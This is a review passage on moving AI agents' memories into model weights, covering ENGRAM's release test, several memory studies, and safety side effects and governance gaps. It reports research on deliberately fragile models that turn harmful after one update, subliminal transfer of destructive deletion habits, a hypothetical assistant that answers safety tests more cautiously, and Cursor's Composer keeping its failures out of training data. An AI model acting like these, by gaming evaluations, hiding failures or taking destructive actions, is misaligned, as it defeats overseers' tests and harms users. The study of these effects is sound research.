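The edit transferred simple instructions well, using only ten examples for the arithmetic. The paper calls the translation and capitals results highly comparable to full prompting, but this is not true of the capitals. Recall of the invented pairs also dropped significantly when the questions used a different template from the examples used to make the edit. Dennis and colleagues write many versions of each fact to avoid this weakness in ordinary fine-tuning.

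The conversion can also go the other way. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) turns a change to a model's weights into vectors added to the model's internal values while it runs. With its original weights unchanged, the model had nearly the same accuracy as the updated model.

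## Testing what was transferred and deleting the written record

After training a model on an agent's notes, an operator has to decide whether the agent should still be able to read them. Notes take up storage and context, and Wang and colleagues found that putting a context back in the prompt after distilling it into the weights can lower accuracy. But if the notes are deleted, the agent loses anything that training missed. *ENGRAM* decides separately whether to train on a memory and whether to remove it, and removes a memory only after testing the model without it.

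### One skill from admission to release

ENGRAM files an agent's records by skill. One skill is bridge reasoning, or answering a question by first finding the person or thing that links two facts. One record under this skill shows how a stronger teacher model worked out which actor appeared in both *D.C. Cab* and *Barney Miller*. It contains the evidence the teacher was given, the answer (Max Gail) and a label for the source.

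The program first decides whether to train on the skill, a step called admission. It admits a skill that the agent already performs fairly well, provided there are enough records and the agent has improved since any earlier training on it. It also admits any skill with at least two successful teacher demonstrations, even if the agent always fails at it. Without the demonstration rule, scores fell on all six benchmarks, by 1.9 to 4.5 points.

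The program then sets some records aside as test questions, or probes, and trains an adapter on the others. The adapter learns to produce the recorded answer or action while guidance from the store is in the prompt, so good training results don't show that the model can do this without the guidance.

The release test compares the updated model without retrieval against the original model with retrieval on the same probes. After the first round of training, the updated model passed two of the five bridge-reasoning probes and the original model passed four, so the Max Gail record stayed in the store. After the second round, the updated model passed three and the original model passed two, so the program released the record.

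Five probes are too few for a reliable decision, because a model with an even chance of passing each would pass three or more half the time. The original model's score fell from four to two although its weights had not changed, so different probes, different retrieved records or chance must explain part of the reversal. In a shopping task, the program released records for another skill after only three probes.

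### The release condition

Let *w* be the share of probes that the updated model passes without retrieval, and *m* the share that the original model passes with it. The rule is

*z* = *u* × *b* × 1[*N* > 0] × 1[*w* − *m* ≥ *δ*] × 1[*w* > *α*],

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The program releases the records only if *z* is 1. This requires that it admitted the skill (*u* = 1), that the skill supplied at least one valid training example (*b* = 1), and that there were probes to test it on (*N* > 0). The updated model's score must also be high enough relative to the original model's, and above a fixed minimum *α*. A negative *δ* allows a small loss.

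In this example with invented scores, *δ* is −0.10, *α* is 0.50, and a coding assistant has 20 probes for each of two skills. For writing Polars code, the updated model scores 0.80 and the original model with its notes scores 0.85. The difference of −0.05 is within the permitted loss and 0.80 is above the minimum, so the program releases the notes. For repairing database migrations, the scores are 0.60 and 0.90. The updated model's score is above the minimum, but the difference of −0.30 exceeds the permitted loss, so the program keeps those notes.

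In use, a router assigns each request to a skill. If the skill has passed, the adapter answers without retrieved records. One later question asked which university's athletics hall of fame included Richard Williams's former assistant. Both models received the same ten paragraphs of evidence. The original model named the university where Williams had coached, while the adapted model first identified the assistant and then gave the right university. The adapted model applied the bridge-reasoning skill to new people. The example doesn't show whether it remembers anything about Max Gail, and the release condition doesn't test for that.

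### How much retrieval ENGRAM could remove

The benchmarks cover a survival game (Crafter), household tasks, online shopping and three kinds of question answering. The table gives percentage scores for Qwen3-8B.

| | Crafter | ALFWorld | WebShop | HotpotQA | WebQuestions | FinQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights, with retrieval | 26.9 | 82.1 | 75.0 | 64.2 | 50.6 | 64.0 |
| Trained, without retrieval | 30.8 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 68.0 | 51.5 | 66.9 |
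| Full ENGRAM | 34.2 | 90.3 | 83.4 | 71.5 | 53.7 | 69.3 |

Training alone beat retrieval alone on every benchmark, but by less than a point on WebQuestions. The full system, which kept retrieval for some skills, scored 2.2 to 5.2 points higher than training alone. It scored highest of the methods compared on four of the six benchmarks, though it led by only 0.4 points on ALFWorld.

The comparison may put retrieval at a disadvantage. For ALFWorld, the researchers list 19 records in the initial store, while the training settings imply about 6,700 separate decisions. If the original model could search only those 19 records, it had much less to draw on than the trained model did.

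The researchers tested deletion on one trained model and a store of 600 HotpotQA records covering five skills. Three skills passed. One failed because the updated model did worse than the original model with retrieval, and another improved but still scored too low. The program archived 331 records (55.2 per cent) and left 269 available. The researchers then compared this deletion policy with three others on new questions. F1 measures overlap with the reference answer, and the brackets give 95 per cent intervals.

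| Policy | Retrievable records | F1 | Change from keeping all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 600 | 71.1 | |
| Release after the test | 269 | 70.9 | −0.2 (−0.6 to 0.2) |
| Release the same number at random | 269 | 67.6 | −3.5 (−3.9 to −3.1) |
| Release immediately after training | 13 | 66.8 | −4.3 (−4.6 to −4.0) |

Random release removed as many records as tested release but reduced accuracy far more, so the choice of skills matters. Immediate release archived 256 more records than tested release, and nearly all of its accuracy loss came with those extra records.

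This is good evidence for testing before removal, but it comes from one training run on one benchmark. HotpotQA also supplies the evidence with each question, so the records mainly show the model how to answer. Deleting the only record of a fact, such as a customer's database address, could do more damage. The savings also varied. On ALFWorld, ENGRAM processed 42.8 per cent fewer input tokens than the original model with retrieval but took about 50 per cent longer per task.

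### The same memories in weights and in context

A robotics experiment found much less benefit from training. In *Externalise the Memory*, Tu (2026) asked whether an agent should store its experience in its weights or look it up. Tu pre-registered the study, writing down the hypotheses and main tests before training any model.

The task was to move a simulated robot arm to within 5 cm of a cube. Gemma-4-31B received an image of the scene and chose where the arm should go. After each attempt, it wrote a short lesson. On later attempts, it also received lessons from similar scenes, along with the starting images of those scenes.

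Tu used the resulting attempts to train four adapters for the same model. All four learned from the same 2,791 rounds of movement and differed only in what they learned to write before each action. Tu tested each adapter for 100 attempts without retrieval. Tu also tested one with the frozen store of 547 lessons attached, and later did the same with the other three and with the model with no adapter. The figures are percentages of successful attempts.

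| What the adapter learned to write | Without the store | With the store |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 22 | 48 |
| Actions only | 25 | 53 |
| Reasoning and actions | 15 | 49 |
| Lesson summary and actions | 19 | 55 |
| Lesson summary, reasoning and actions | 26 | 53 |

The 22 per cent comes from a separate set of runs. In the main registered test, the adapter trained on lesson summaries and reasoning beat the one trained on actions alone by one percentage point. Attaching the store to the reasoning adapter raised its success rate by 34 points, from 15 to 49 per cent. That comparison was not registered. In a registered one, the reasoning adapter with the store beat the lesson-and-reasoning adapter without it by 23 points. With the store attached, no adapter made a detectable difference.

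The one-point result is weaker than it looks because each adapter got only 100 attempts. With that many attempts, only a gain of about 14 points would have been statistically significant, but Tu had set 10 points as the smallest gain worth finding. Tu therefore withdrew the claim that this training moves memory into the weights, but did not declare it false.

Tu explains the results by distinguishing a correction that holds on average from one that depends on the situation. As an invented example, suppose the arm aims 4 cm too far left for cubes in one area and 16 cm too far left in another. An adapter that always shifts the aim 10 cm to the right is correct on average but misses by 6 cm in both areas, which is outside the tolerance. A lesson from a similar scene can supply the right shift each time.

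The arm's first moves fit this account. All four adapters shifted the aim sideways by an average of 7 to 8 cm. Without the store, the size of the shift did not follow what each scene required, but with it the correlation was moderate, at 0.29 to 0.49.

However, a neural network can learn a different response for each situation, so the result may be due to too little data or too small an adapter. The two routes also carried slightly different material, because the context included images from past attempts and the lesson summaries were only text. In a harder task with two arms, attaching a smaller store raised success from 14 to 20 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

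### The training method and the kind of memory

Tu's adapters were trained to imitate recorded attempts and then to prefer good rounds to bad ones. The absence of on-policy distillation may matter a great deal. In *Route to Remember* (2026), a model trained by on-policy self-distillation reached 59.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.9 per cent for the original model reading the extracted memories in context. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reached 36.9 per cent, so a test of fine-tuning alone would have favoured keeping the memories in context.

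Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights*, split the experience of agents that operated phone apps into four kinds of item. They put the same items either in the context or into an adapter and compared success on new tasks. Recurrence is how often an item turns up in unrelated tasks in the same app. Dependence on state is how much less reliable an item becomes when the app's current state only roughly matches the state the item came from. The last column gives the advantage of weights over context in percentage points.

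| Kind of item | Recurrence | Dependence on state | Weights minus context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a button or field is | 0.39 | 0.10 | +4.9 |
| A failed action and the one that worked | 0.45 | 0.53 | +1.5 |
| What must be true before an action works | 0.32 | 0.56 | −4.1 |
| A sequence of steps | 0.05 | 0.66 | −4.2 |

Both destinations improved on the original agent for every kind of item. A rule based on recurrence and dependence on state picked the better destination in all 24 combinations of item, model and environment. Each kind of item gave much the same result across models and environments, so this is little more evidence for the rule than sorting four kinds correctly. Still, sending each kind to its better destination beat the better single destination by 3.5 points on average.

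The advantage for failed actions and their corrections was uncertain and appears to conflict with Tu's finding that lessons helped only in context. Tu suggests that lessons stating general rules are suited to being stored in the weights, but the robot's lessons were corrections for particular scenes.

### Improvement with fixed weights

An agent can also improve substantially without training. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model fixed and revises the agent's written memory. The agent attempts each task eight times. A judge model looks for failures and for successes reached by faulty reasoning, and the program compares the attempts and writes a lesson, including when it applies. It then checks the lesson against similar entries, discards duplicates and replaces outdated advice.

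In one task, the agent had to create a project on GitLab, a site for sharing code, and add two members. It succeeded once in eight attempts. Hippo recorded that an "Invite team members" link led to documentation instead of the membership page. On four similar tasks, the agent succeeded in all eight attempts with this lesson and in none without memory.

The researchers chose that example, but Hippo raised scores by 7 to 9 points for all four models they tested, on both web tasks and software repair. With GPT-5.6 Sol, success on the web tasks rose from 64.2 to 72.9 per cent, and the cost per task rose from $1.93 to $2.17.

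The gains depended on careful editing. Over a long series of software tasks, two other memory systems at first helped GPT-5.6 Sol but later made it perform worse than it did with no memory. After 400 tasks they held 270 and 665 entries, while Hippo held 83 and was still ahead. Too much editing also did harm. A version that could freely rewrite old entries scored 54.6 per cent on the web tasks, well below the agent with no memory.

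Song and colleagues did not train a model on the same lessons, so their results don't show that text works better than weights. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues against storing lessons as text because the agent's competence without its notes never changes. This is true of Hippo, since removing its store of notes would remove the gains. This limitation matters less to an operator who can always supply the notes.

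### When consolidation is worth doing

Training looks most worthwhile for knowledge that comes up often, stays valid for a long time and applies similarly across situations, such as the layout of an app or a standard way of answering questions. Facts that change, and advice that depends on a task's current state, are better left as text.

Even where training helps, retrieval usually adds something. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, ran an agent through 109 tasks in four environments. Placing its earlier attempts in the context raised success from 28.8 to 49.4 per cent, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6. In the recorded runs, the agent often skipped inspecting the current task and checking its work when it had earlier attempts to read. Training partly restored both habits, which may explain the small extra gain.

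Retrieval may also help with tasks that the release test doesn't cover. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports that adapters alone often failed badly on kinds of task harder than those they were trained on, while adapters combined with retrieval generally did best. ENGRAM's probes come from successful past attempts, so a skill could pass the release test and still fail on harder tasks after its records are deleted.

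But keeping the notes doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. Wu and colleagues found that adding a note changed the agent's next action in 42 per cent of cases before training, but in only 15 to 22 per cent after training on the same items, for the kinds they report. Some of this drop is harmless, because the model may already do what the note advises, but it could make a later correction less effective.

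### What remains readable

ENGRAM keeps the text of the records it releases. It moved the 331 HotpotQA records to an archive that the agent can't search, and it can keep a separate collection of old training examples for later rounds. The decision log links each release to the model version tested, the number of training examples and probes, both scores and the thresholds. An investigator could still open the Max Gail record, see that it contributed to both rounds of training, and find out why ENGRAM removed it from the store.

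If the operator also deleted the archive and the old training examples, the log would still show that bridge reasoning had passed by three probes to two, but not what the agent had learned from or whether any of it was false. The label identifying the teacher as the source would also be gone. Nothing in the method would prevent this deletion unless a rule required the operator to keep the text.

Questioning the model can't replace the deleted text. A search of a written store can show that it contains nothing about a person's salary, but the models in *Route to Remember* invented specific salaries and body weights that were never in the data, and gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Dennis and colleagues' adapter got about one question in five wrong, and nobody could have identified the wrong answers without the original conversations.

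A model's failure to produce a fact doesn't prove that the fact is gone. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) found that identical training on the same facts could lead to different recall, depending on which forms of request the model had practised earlier. Changing the context could also make a learned fact available or unavailable. If a customer asks a company to delete an address, the model might fail to give it in one test but produce it later under a different prompt. *ENGRAM* warns that taking a record out of retrieval does not remove what training has already put into the weights.

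## What else changes when memories enter the weights

ENGRAM's release test checks only whether an updated model can, without its notes, use the skill the operator wanted to teach. Training a coding assistant to use Polars could also make it more willing to write malware, because both behaviours depend on the same weights, and it could still pass a test on Polars. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., ICML 2026) proves that no test of a model's answers can guarantee that the model will stay safe after further training, even on harmless data. An operator therefore can't rely on a single safety test run before the first consolidation.

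### Same answers, different weights

The proof defines alignment narrowly. Given a list of forbidden question-and-answer pairs, such as a request for help with a bomb and a set of working instructions, a model is aligned if it never gives a forbidden answer. A black-box test checks this using only the model's inputs and outputs. Bakman and colleagues then define a stricter property, which requires the model to stay aligned after one training step of any size on a given dataset.

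A model can have the first property without the second because many different sets of weights give identical answers. Suppose a toy model multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Model A has weights of 1 and 1, and model B has weights of 10 and 0.1. Both return exactly the number they receive, so no input can tell them apart. Now train each for one step on the same example, in which an input of 1 should give 1.1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss, each weight grows by 0.01 times the other weight:

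Model A: 1.01 × 1.01 ≈ 1.02

Model B: 10.001 × 0.2 ≈ 2.00

Model A has moved slightly towards the target, while model B has shot far past it.

The proof does this with matrices. If a layer computes *W*₂*W*₁*x*, replacing *W*₁ with *AW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*A*⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged, because *A*⁻¹*A* cancels. But the replacement changes how the layer responds to training. Bakman and colleagues show that someone can choose *A* so that a single training step on a given dataset makes the model give a particular forbidden answer, even if the data is unrelated to that answer. The number of forbidden answers that can be hidden in a model this way can grow in proportion to its number of spare weights. The proof shows that such models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them.

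### One update on harmless data

To show the effect in language models, the researchers built fragile versions of a Llama model and a Mistral model. They trained each to behave well at first but badly after one more training step on 32 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They then applied one training step to both the fragile and ordinary versions, using either those examples or other harmless data from Dolly, another collection of instructions, or GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

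The table gives percentages for the Llama model. The trivia questions test honesty, because the researchers trained the fragile version to give deliberately false answers after the update. The private facts are about invented authors.

| Version and update | Safe replies to harmful requests | Correct trivia answers | Private facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before | 97.5 | 58.8 | 0 |
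| Ordinary, after Alpaca | 97.3 | 58.2 | 0 |
| Fragile, before | 95.4 | 54.9 | 0 |
| Fragile, after the same Alpaca examples | 8.5 | 6.2 | 100 |
| Fragile, after Dolly | 22.3 | 52.6 | 100 |
| Fragile, after GSM8K | 92.3 | 54.9 | 0 |

The fragile version looked nearly normal before the update and failed badly on all three measures after it. On two other sets of harmful requests, it still replied safely about half the time. The effect largely disappeared when the update used maths problems, and the researchers could not produce it with a step one-tenth the size.

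The ordinary versions barely changed. At the standard step size, the largest drop was in Mistral's rate of safe replies to harmful requests, which fell from 85.2 to 78.6 per cent after the maths update. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that extreme fragility arises naturally, though they think milder forms might appear after many updates. Consolidation involves many more steps than their experiment did: Dennis and colleagues' adapter took about 18,000 steps.

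### What ordinary training changes

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of training in models that had not been deliberately made fragile. They trained four small models on maths or programming and tested 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, flattery and willingness to accept correction.

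Supervised fine-tuning changed the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, up or down, with changes ranging from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 18. Of the 60 combinations of model and measure, 30 got worse and 28 got better. Training on maths therefore altered unrelated behaviour in ways that were hard to predict, rather than simply making the models less safe.

Reinforcement learning on the same tasks changed the scores by only 1.53 points on average. On-policy distillation may also have smaller side effects, because it too trains a model on its own attempts, but Elcock and colleagues did not test it.

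Training can include a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions, measured by KL divergence. In the two models tested with this penalty, the strongest version reduced the average change from 4.68 to 2.29 points but also removed some of the improvements. Stopping training early is unlikely to be enough, because substantial changes had often appeared by the time the model learned the task.

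### Drift through training and through notes

Agents that learn from their own experience can become less safe by either route. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models that train on tasks they set themselves. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and trains on the results. Its safety, measured every ten steps, declined gradually over 200 steps. Every model tested scored lower on safety after this kind of self-training, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. An agent trained to operate a computer also stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

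Some of the Absolute-Zero models were base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants, so their decline is weaker evidence that self-training erodes deliberate safety training. But the computer agent and a 70-billion-parameter Llama assistant declined too. Extra safety training afterwards raised one Absolute-Zero model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its starting level.

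Shao and colleagues also tested an agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose weights never changed. It wrote down strategies while repairing software. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before it had these notes, and 54.4 per cent with the notes in its context. Telling it to treat its memories as references and to decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9 per cent.

In a simulated customer-service job, an agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. Its behaviour had been stable, but its rate of unsafe responses jumped at round 60. This was a single simulation of 100 rounds. The experiments on notes and on weights also used different models and tests, so they can't show which route is more dangerous.

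Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether the content of such notes or merely their length made agents less safe. The agents collected experience only from harmless tasks. On a test of harmful web requests, the notes raised the share that succeeded from 37 to 51 per cent with GPT-4o and from 17 to 22 per cent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With equally long general instructions in place of the notes, the shares were 38 and 17 per cent. The notes mostly described how to get things done, which made the agents readier to act. Adding records of refusals made the agents safer, but they also began refusing harmless requests.

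An agent's behaviour can therefore change while its weights stay fixed, but an operator can undo the change by deleting the notes. If the operator distils the notes into the weights, the student will probably also learn the teacher's greater willingness to carry out harmful requests. Neither team tested this distillation step.

### Subliminal learning

Removing harmful examples from the training data may not remove their influence. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the setup in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A teacher model is given a prompt saying that it loves cats, then continues lists of random numbers. A program discards any output containing something other than numbers and separators. A student model trained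 on the remaining lists may then name the cat as its favourite animal, even though its training data doesn't include the prompt.

This is a form of context distillation in which the training text shows no visible sign of the context. One explanation is that the teacher's prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal values, and that fine-tuning teaches the student a similar vector. This explanation comes from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), as summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

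Cloud and colleagues found experimentally that the effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model or from models that behaved very similarly. The researchers also proved that if the two share their starting weights, a small enough training step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher's behaviour, as measured by the loss used to train the teacher. An agent that trains on its own output meets this condition.

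Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. Before training on a teacher model's numbers, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, the share rose to 50.4 per cent with a rank-32 adapter but was only 1.0 per cent with a rank-2 adapter. With the larger adapter, the share fell to 12.9 per cent when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. A preference for dolphins did not transfer, and they found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

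This sensitivity to the prompt makes a trait easy to miss. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on number lists the owl-loving model had generated. They repeated this for ten generations, each time training a fresh copy on the previous student's lists. Averaged over three such chains, the first student mentioned owls in 55.6 per cent of answers and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but their internal values still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the owl-loving teachers' did. When the researchers added the students' average difference to the original model's internal values, it mentioned owls in 18.9 per cent of answers, even without the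 system prompt.

The trait weakened across generations but persisted. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable number lists, so the figures may not be typical. Each generation also started from a fresh copy of the model, unlike an agent that keeps updating the same weights. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes acquires a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so testing only for the teacher's trait could miss the change.

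### Unsafe habits in an agent's records

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, found that an unsafe habit can transfer in a similar way to a fondness for owls. They trained a teacher agent to delete things when it had safer choices, such as archiving a file. The teacher then did 400 safe jobs, such as reading files and writing reports. They filtered out every record that mentioned deletion or a similar action, which left 64 to 245 records for training, depending on the run.

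The researchers gave the students ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. Students based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model chose a destructive action first in 35.5 per cent of trials, compared with 1.2 per cent for the untrained model. When a simulation carried out the actions, 33.9 per cent of the students' attempts destroyed something irreversibly, compared with 6.4 per cent of the untrained model's.

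These effects are large, but the 35.5 per cent figure comes from three training runs that ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent. Distillation in general caused some of the increase in the first test. Dang and colleagues trained other students on records from a teacher that had learned to choose reversible actions, and these students showed part of the same increase. When agents could investigate before acting, this general effect disappeared but the effect of the deletion habit remained. The researchers also tested a habit of granting everyone full access to files, using a more realistic set of command-line tasks. The student did this first in 7.7 per cent of relevant cases and the untrained model in none.

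The students used adapters, and people had deliberately given the teacher its habit. The result means that an operator can't rely on a keyword filter to clean an agent's records before consolidation if the agent has already developed a bad habit.

### Errors that become lasting behaviour

Notes can also go wrong before training starts. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that memories became less useful as agents kept compressing and rewriting them. The agents sometimes drew a general lesson from experiences that had little in common. The same experiences could also produce different memories if the agent processed them in a different order.

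Training can then make these mistakes permanent, along with any records someone has deliberately corrupted. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* accepts this objection to consolidation and calls for separate controls on the written store and the weights.

### Could an agent's goals change?

These experiments measure refusals, preferences and choices of action. The 2026 LessWrong post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes three ways that learning after release might also change an agent's goals.

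Developers also lose control over what the model learns from. A company can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour before release, but afterwards the agent learns from whatever job it has. The post compares this with people who become less honest about how they spend their time when they are paid by the hour. This pathway has the most experimental support. Shao and colleagues saw safety decline after training on ordinary tasks, and Cursor's Composer learned to keep its failures out of its training data. But these changes in behaviour don't show that a model acquired a new long-term goal.

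Another possible change is value systematisation, in which an agent comes to see its values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. A person might start with everyday moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about maximising total welfare. An assistant trained to be helpful, harmless and honest might notice that these aims conflict and decide that one of them overrides the others. Today it would usually lose that conclusion when the session ends, but an agent with lasting memory could keep it. This is conjecture, as the post cites no experiment in which it happened and acknowledges that several other researchers disagree about whether agents would reflect on their goals this way.

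The last possible change is memetic spread, in which goals pass between copies of a model through shared memories or shared updates. The evidence is indirect. Some chatbot personas have encouraged users to call them up in new chats and to post descriptions of them online. Experiments on subliminal learning show that traits can pass through training data, but researchers created those traits and arranged the transfer, so the experiments don't show that agents would spread goals on their own.

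According to the post, all these risks are much more severe when nobody can read an update and nothing limits how far the model can drift, as may happen with changes to weights. One disadvantage of text is that an agent could copy files describing its personality more easily than a model's weights, but a monitor can read those files and notice a worrying change of goals. Learning after release could also have benefits, such as letting developers quickly train away a newly discovered fault.

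### How a safety test goes out of date

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, uses an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot to explain the problem. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws and writes secure code by default. Once in use, it updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

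Over six months, CodeBot works with security researchers who have good reasons to discuss software flaws, and it gets better at exploiting those flaws. It also learns that users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, so it refuses less often. It may even learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of a safety test and answer them more cautiously than others. The original test results were accurate, but only for weights that are no longer in use.

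CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the essay says that this kind of learning has not yet reached the most capable models. Cursor's Composer is a partial real counterpart, though Cursor tests each new version before releasing it. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a set of lecture slides, Chan warns that a model may adapt to repeated tests if their results influence its training. Chan suggests that two methods may continue to work: classifiers that check a model's outputs during use, and consistency tests, such as whether a self-driving car obeys traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws have changed. Researchers have not yet applied these methods to models that keep learning.

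According to the LessWrong post, some precautions taken during initial training may also lose their value. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, but an agent that keeps learning after release may encounter it later. A filter is less likely to detect the material if someone supplies it one piece at a time than all at once.

### Limiting and reversing the changes

Operators have some ways to reduce side effects besides a KL penalty. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proposes removing the training examples that most degrade alignment. In its tests, a model trained on moderate-gradient examples kept its safe behaviour under small weight changes about as well as the original model did. Updating the weights rarely, as Dorovatas and colleagues recommend, might also help, though they don't measure changes in safety.

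Unlike these methods, adapters can be undone. Detaching one returns the model exactly to the weights that passed the earlier tests. An operator who finds that a Polars adapter has made an assistant less safe can therefore remove the unwanted change without knowing how it arose. By contrast, undoing training on the original weights requires a saved copy.

Someone has to notice a problem before detaching the adapter that causes it, and until then the adapter affects behaviour as any other change to the weights would. In the open models that Nief and colleagues tested, subliminal learning appeared only with adapters. Detaching an adapter also removes the lessons the operator wanted, and recovering them requires the original notes or another round of training. If the operator has merged the adapter into the original weights to make the model simpler to run, there is no longer a separate part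 to remove.

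## Whether exempting external memory opens a two-step route around a ban

Some proposals for governing AI would restrict changes to a model's weights but leave an agent's notes alone. Under such an exemption, an agent could store its lessons as text, and somebody could then train the model on that text. Merging an adapter into a model changes the original weights, even if everything the adapter learned came from an agent's notes. Whether this two-step route avoids the restriction depends on what the rule counts as a change to the weights, and on whether it covers small changes and changes that a person starts.

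### What the proposals cover

The most detailed text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters "using gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Its examples include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and iterative self-play. The definition doesn't depend on where the training data comes from, so training a model on an agent's notes counts as a training run.

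The draft measures training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A run below 10²² FLOP needs no report or approval. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility and may use only techniques on an approved list. The draft prohibits larger runs.

The treaty also prohibits post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training means any training after a model's initial training, including all training on models that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues explain that the lower limit is meant for those existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers have published the weights of many of them, so a treaty can't realistically stop people from using them, but it can try to stop large modifications.

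The closest thing to a memory exemption is in the treaty's definition of "methods used to create frontier models". The definition includes data generation and post-training but excludes methods that don't change a trained model's parameters, "such as prompting". Notes and retrieval work by putting text in the prompt, so they are excluded too. However, the definition was written for the treaty's limits on research and doesn't affect its limits on training.

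An earlier version of the treaty appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its *Article VIII* restricts research that improves these methods, but research into better note-taking would escape the restriction because *Article II* excludes prompting from the definition. The November 2025 draft keeps the definition, but its research article no longer uses the term. Instead, it restricts improvements to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems" if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing needed. The commentary on this article also covers advances in inference, which means running a trained model. A much better memory system might therefore fall within the aim of the research ban but outside its wording.

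A second change concerns small-scale training. The earlier version restricted research into training methods optimised for consumer hardware. This could have covered work on small adapters like Dennis and colleagues', which take an hour and a half to train on a data-centre chip and about eight hours on a home graphics card. The later draft instead restricts methods that would allow the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that are "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". Approval of larger runs became stricter. *Article IV* on the book's website treats 30 days without an answer from the treaty's agency as consent, unless the agency asks for more time. The three numerical limits did not change, and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 repeats them.

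*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by the campaign group ControlAI, focuses on what an AI does instead of how much computing it uses. One of its safety conditions is that no AI should improve other AIs. The condition applies to "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation instead of being written as code by people. Today's language models are found systems because training is a form of optimisation. The plan would keep them from playing a major role in improving AI. A coding assistant could still correct typos or write a trivial function, but a language model could not train itself by optimising its parameters. ControlAI's later briefs for national governments, described in *The Direct Institutional Plan*, propose prohibiting automated AI research as a precursor to superintelligence.

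Scientists from China and Western countries proposed a related red line at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing in March 2024. It would forbid any AI system from copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

### The two-step argument

The argument against a memory exemption runs as follows:

1. A rule restricts changes to a model's weights but exempts prompts, notes and other external memory.
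2. An agent can therefore write down lessons from its work without anyone's permission.
3. Training on those lessons can move much of their content into the weights.
4. The rule doesn't stop the agent or its operator from doing this training.
5. The agent's experience can therefore change its weights without breaking the rule.

The experiments support the third premise for some kinds of content. Dennis and colleagues' adapter answered about 80 per cent of questions about past conversations without access to the text, but Tu's robot gained almost nothing from having its lessons in the weights.

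The fourth premise does not follow from the first, because permission to keep notes does not include permission to train on them, much as owning a book doesn't give someone the right to print copies. Whether the fourth premise is true depends on how the rule treats training.

### If every change to the weights is covered

The fourth premise is false under a rule that covers every change to the weights. Fine-tuning, context distillation and sleep phases all train weights, so the rule covers them even if a person started the run. It also covers them when the data started as exempt notes, because the exemption applies only while the notes are used as notes.

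An operator might argue that an adapter leaves the original weights untouched. That argument could work against a rule that refers only to "the model's weights", but it is weaker against the MIRI draft, which describes parameters as "specifications of the propagation of information through a neural network". An adapter's numbers fit that description because every input passes through them.

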